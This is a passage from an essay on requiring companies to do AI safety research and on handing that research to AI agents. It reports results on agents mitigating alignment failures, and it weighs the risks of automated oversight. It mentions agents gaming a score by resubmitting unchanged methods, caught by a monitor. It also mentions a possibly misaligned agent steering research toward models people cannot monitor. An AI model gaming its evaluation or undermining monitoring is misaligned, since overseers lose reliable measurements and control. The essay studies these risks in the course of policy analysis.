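Required work could also make things worse. Another commenter on *Ten people on the inside* feared that a company might decide that people who worry about misalignment cause constant problems, and avoid hiring them. A legal minimum would oblige the company to fill the posts, but it could choose applicants who seemed unlikely to object. It could also keep the team away from the people who train its models. The commenter said some companies already restricted information in this way, and Shah replied that poor communication is normal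 in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people. An outsider would therefore struggle to tell whether a company was isolating its safety team deliberately or just communicating badly.

Required safety research seems more likely to convince the researchers who do it that the risk is real than the executives who only pay for it. Convinced researchers would use better methods and perhaps choose better questions, but the company would be no more willing to act on their findings.

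### When AI agents do the research

AI agents are doing a growing share of research, and they have no careers to protect and don't resent being reassigned. If they can do safety research well, the staff's motivation matters less.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic in August. They chose ten ways in which a model can misbehave, including deception, flattery and helping with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their results, for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

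(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.85 out of 1 would therefore score 0.75. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of their scores on three to five benchmarks, so failing to improve on any one benchmark would make the mean zero. They never saw the test questions, and the evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

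The agents found improvements on all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents were never told about and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents also beat proposals from 28 people with experience in AI safety on all seven failures that the people worked on. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, compared with 20 percent for the human proposals, although Anthropic puts the lead over the best human proposal at only about 20 percent. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because each person had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

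In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of the safety gap in about 60 hours. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72 percent. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap on small models, where two human researchers had closed 23 percent. But the agents' best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems.

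For a sceptical developer, these results matter most for checkable work. Chen and colleagues estimate that running the model for an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. A company could get competent work on a known failure without finding anyone who cares about it. A legal minimum would mean very little if it were counted in staff hours, but it would still apply if it were counted in compute. Shah told Wiblin that agents able to speed up capability research should speed up much alignment research too, provided that the company is willing to devote the compute to it. A required minimum share would supply that compute even if the company were unwilling.

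But in the invented example, even perfectly sound work would only double the sceptic's result, from $6.25 million to $12.5 million. Three quarters of the money would still go to questions that have little to do with the danger.

A monitor also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues looked for cheating carefully, but a company that wanted only a good number for its report would have less reason to do so.

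### Who chooses the question and acts on the answer

In the August study, people still decided which failures to study and which benchmarks would measure them. The agents did equally well whether they started from a human researcher's idea or one of their own, but those ideas concerned how to fix a failure. Chen and colleagues point out that some dangers have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, and then the agents have nothing to improve. The study also appeared under the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the title limited to "well-characterized" failures describes the result better.

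Agents can choose questions to some extent. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a person described an area in a sentence or two, and the agent wrote its own candidate questions and picked one. It produced 77 candidates across nine fields. But these were social problems that anyone can study with open data, and the designers excluded questions without a public answer to check against, which would rule out the question of what a model really aims at.

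Judging the results is also hard to delegate. Suppose each of ten tests has a 30 percent chance of missing a hidden danger. The chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million if the tests are independent, but 30 percent if they all share the same blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues warn that results from AI agents are likely to be more correlated than results from different people, because the agents share training and data. A sceptical executive with a hundred clean reports from copies of one model might feel very safe with little more evidence than a single report would give.

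There are also strong reasons not to let a possibly misaligned agent direct research into misalignment. Pistillo and colleagues warn that it could approve safety experiments that waste resources, or steer the company towards models that people can't monitor. According to their report, people at the leading companies still set the overall direction and make the important go-or-stop decisions. But competition gives companies a reason to remove each remaining human step, and Claude already leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People review only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag each week.

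Automation may therefore make the quality of safety research depend on the beliefs of fewer people. Among hundreds of human safety researchers, some will pursue a worrying result that their managers would prefer to forget. When a company uses agents instead, a handful of people write the instructions and read the summaries. If those people are sceptics, there may be nobody else who can notice what the agents were never asked to study.

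Written instructions are easier to inspect than motives. A regulator could read the instructions a company gives its AI agents, or have an outside institute write some for the agents to carry out on the company's newest models. Letting outsiders choose the questions would then take far less time than it does with human researchers, who need months to learn a new subject. The company's leaders would still decide whether to delay a model because of the findings.
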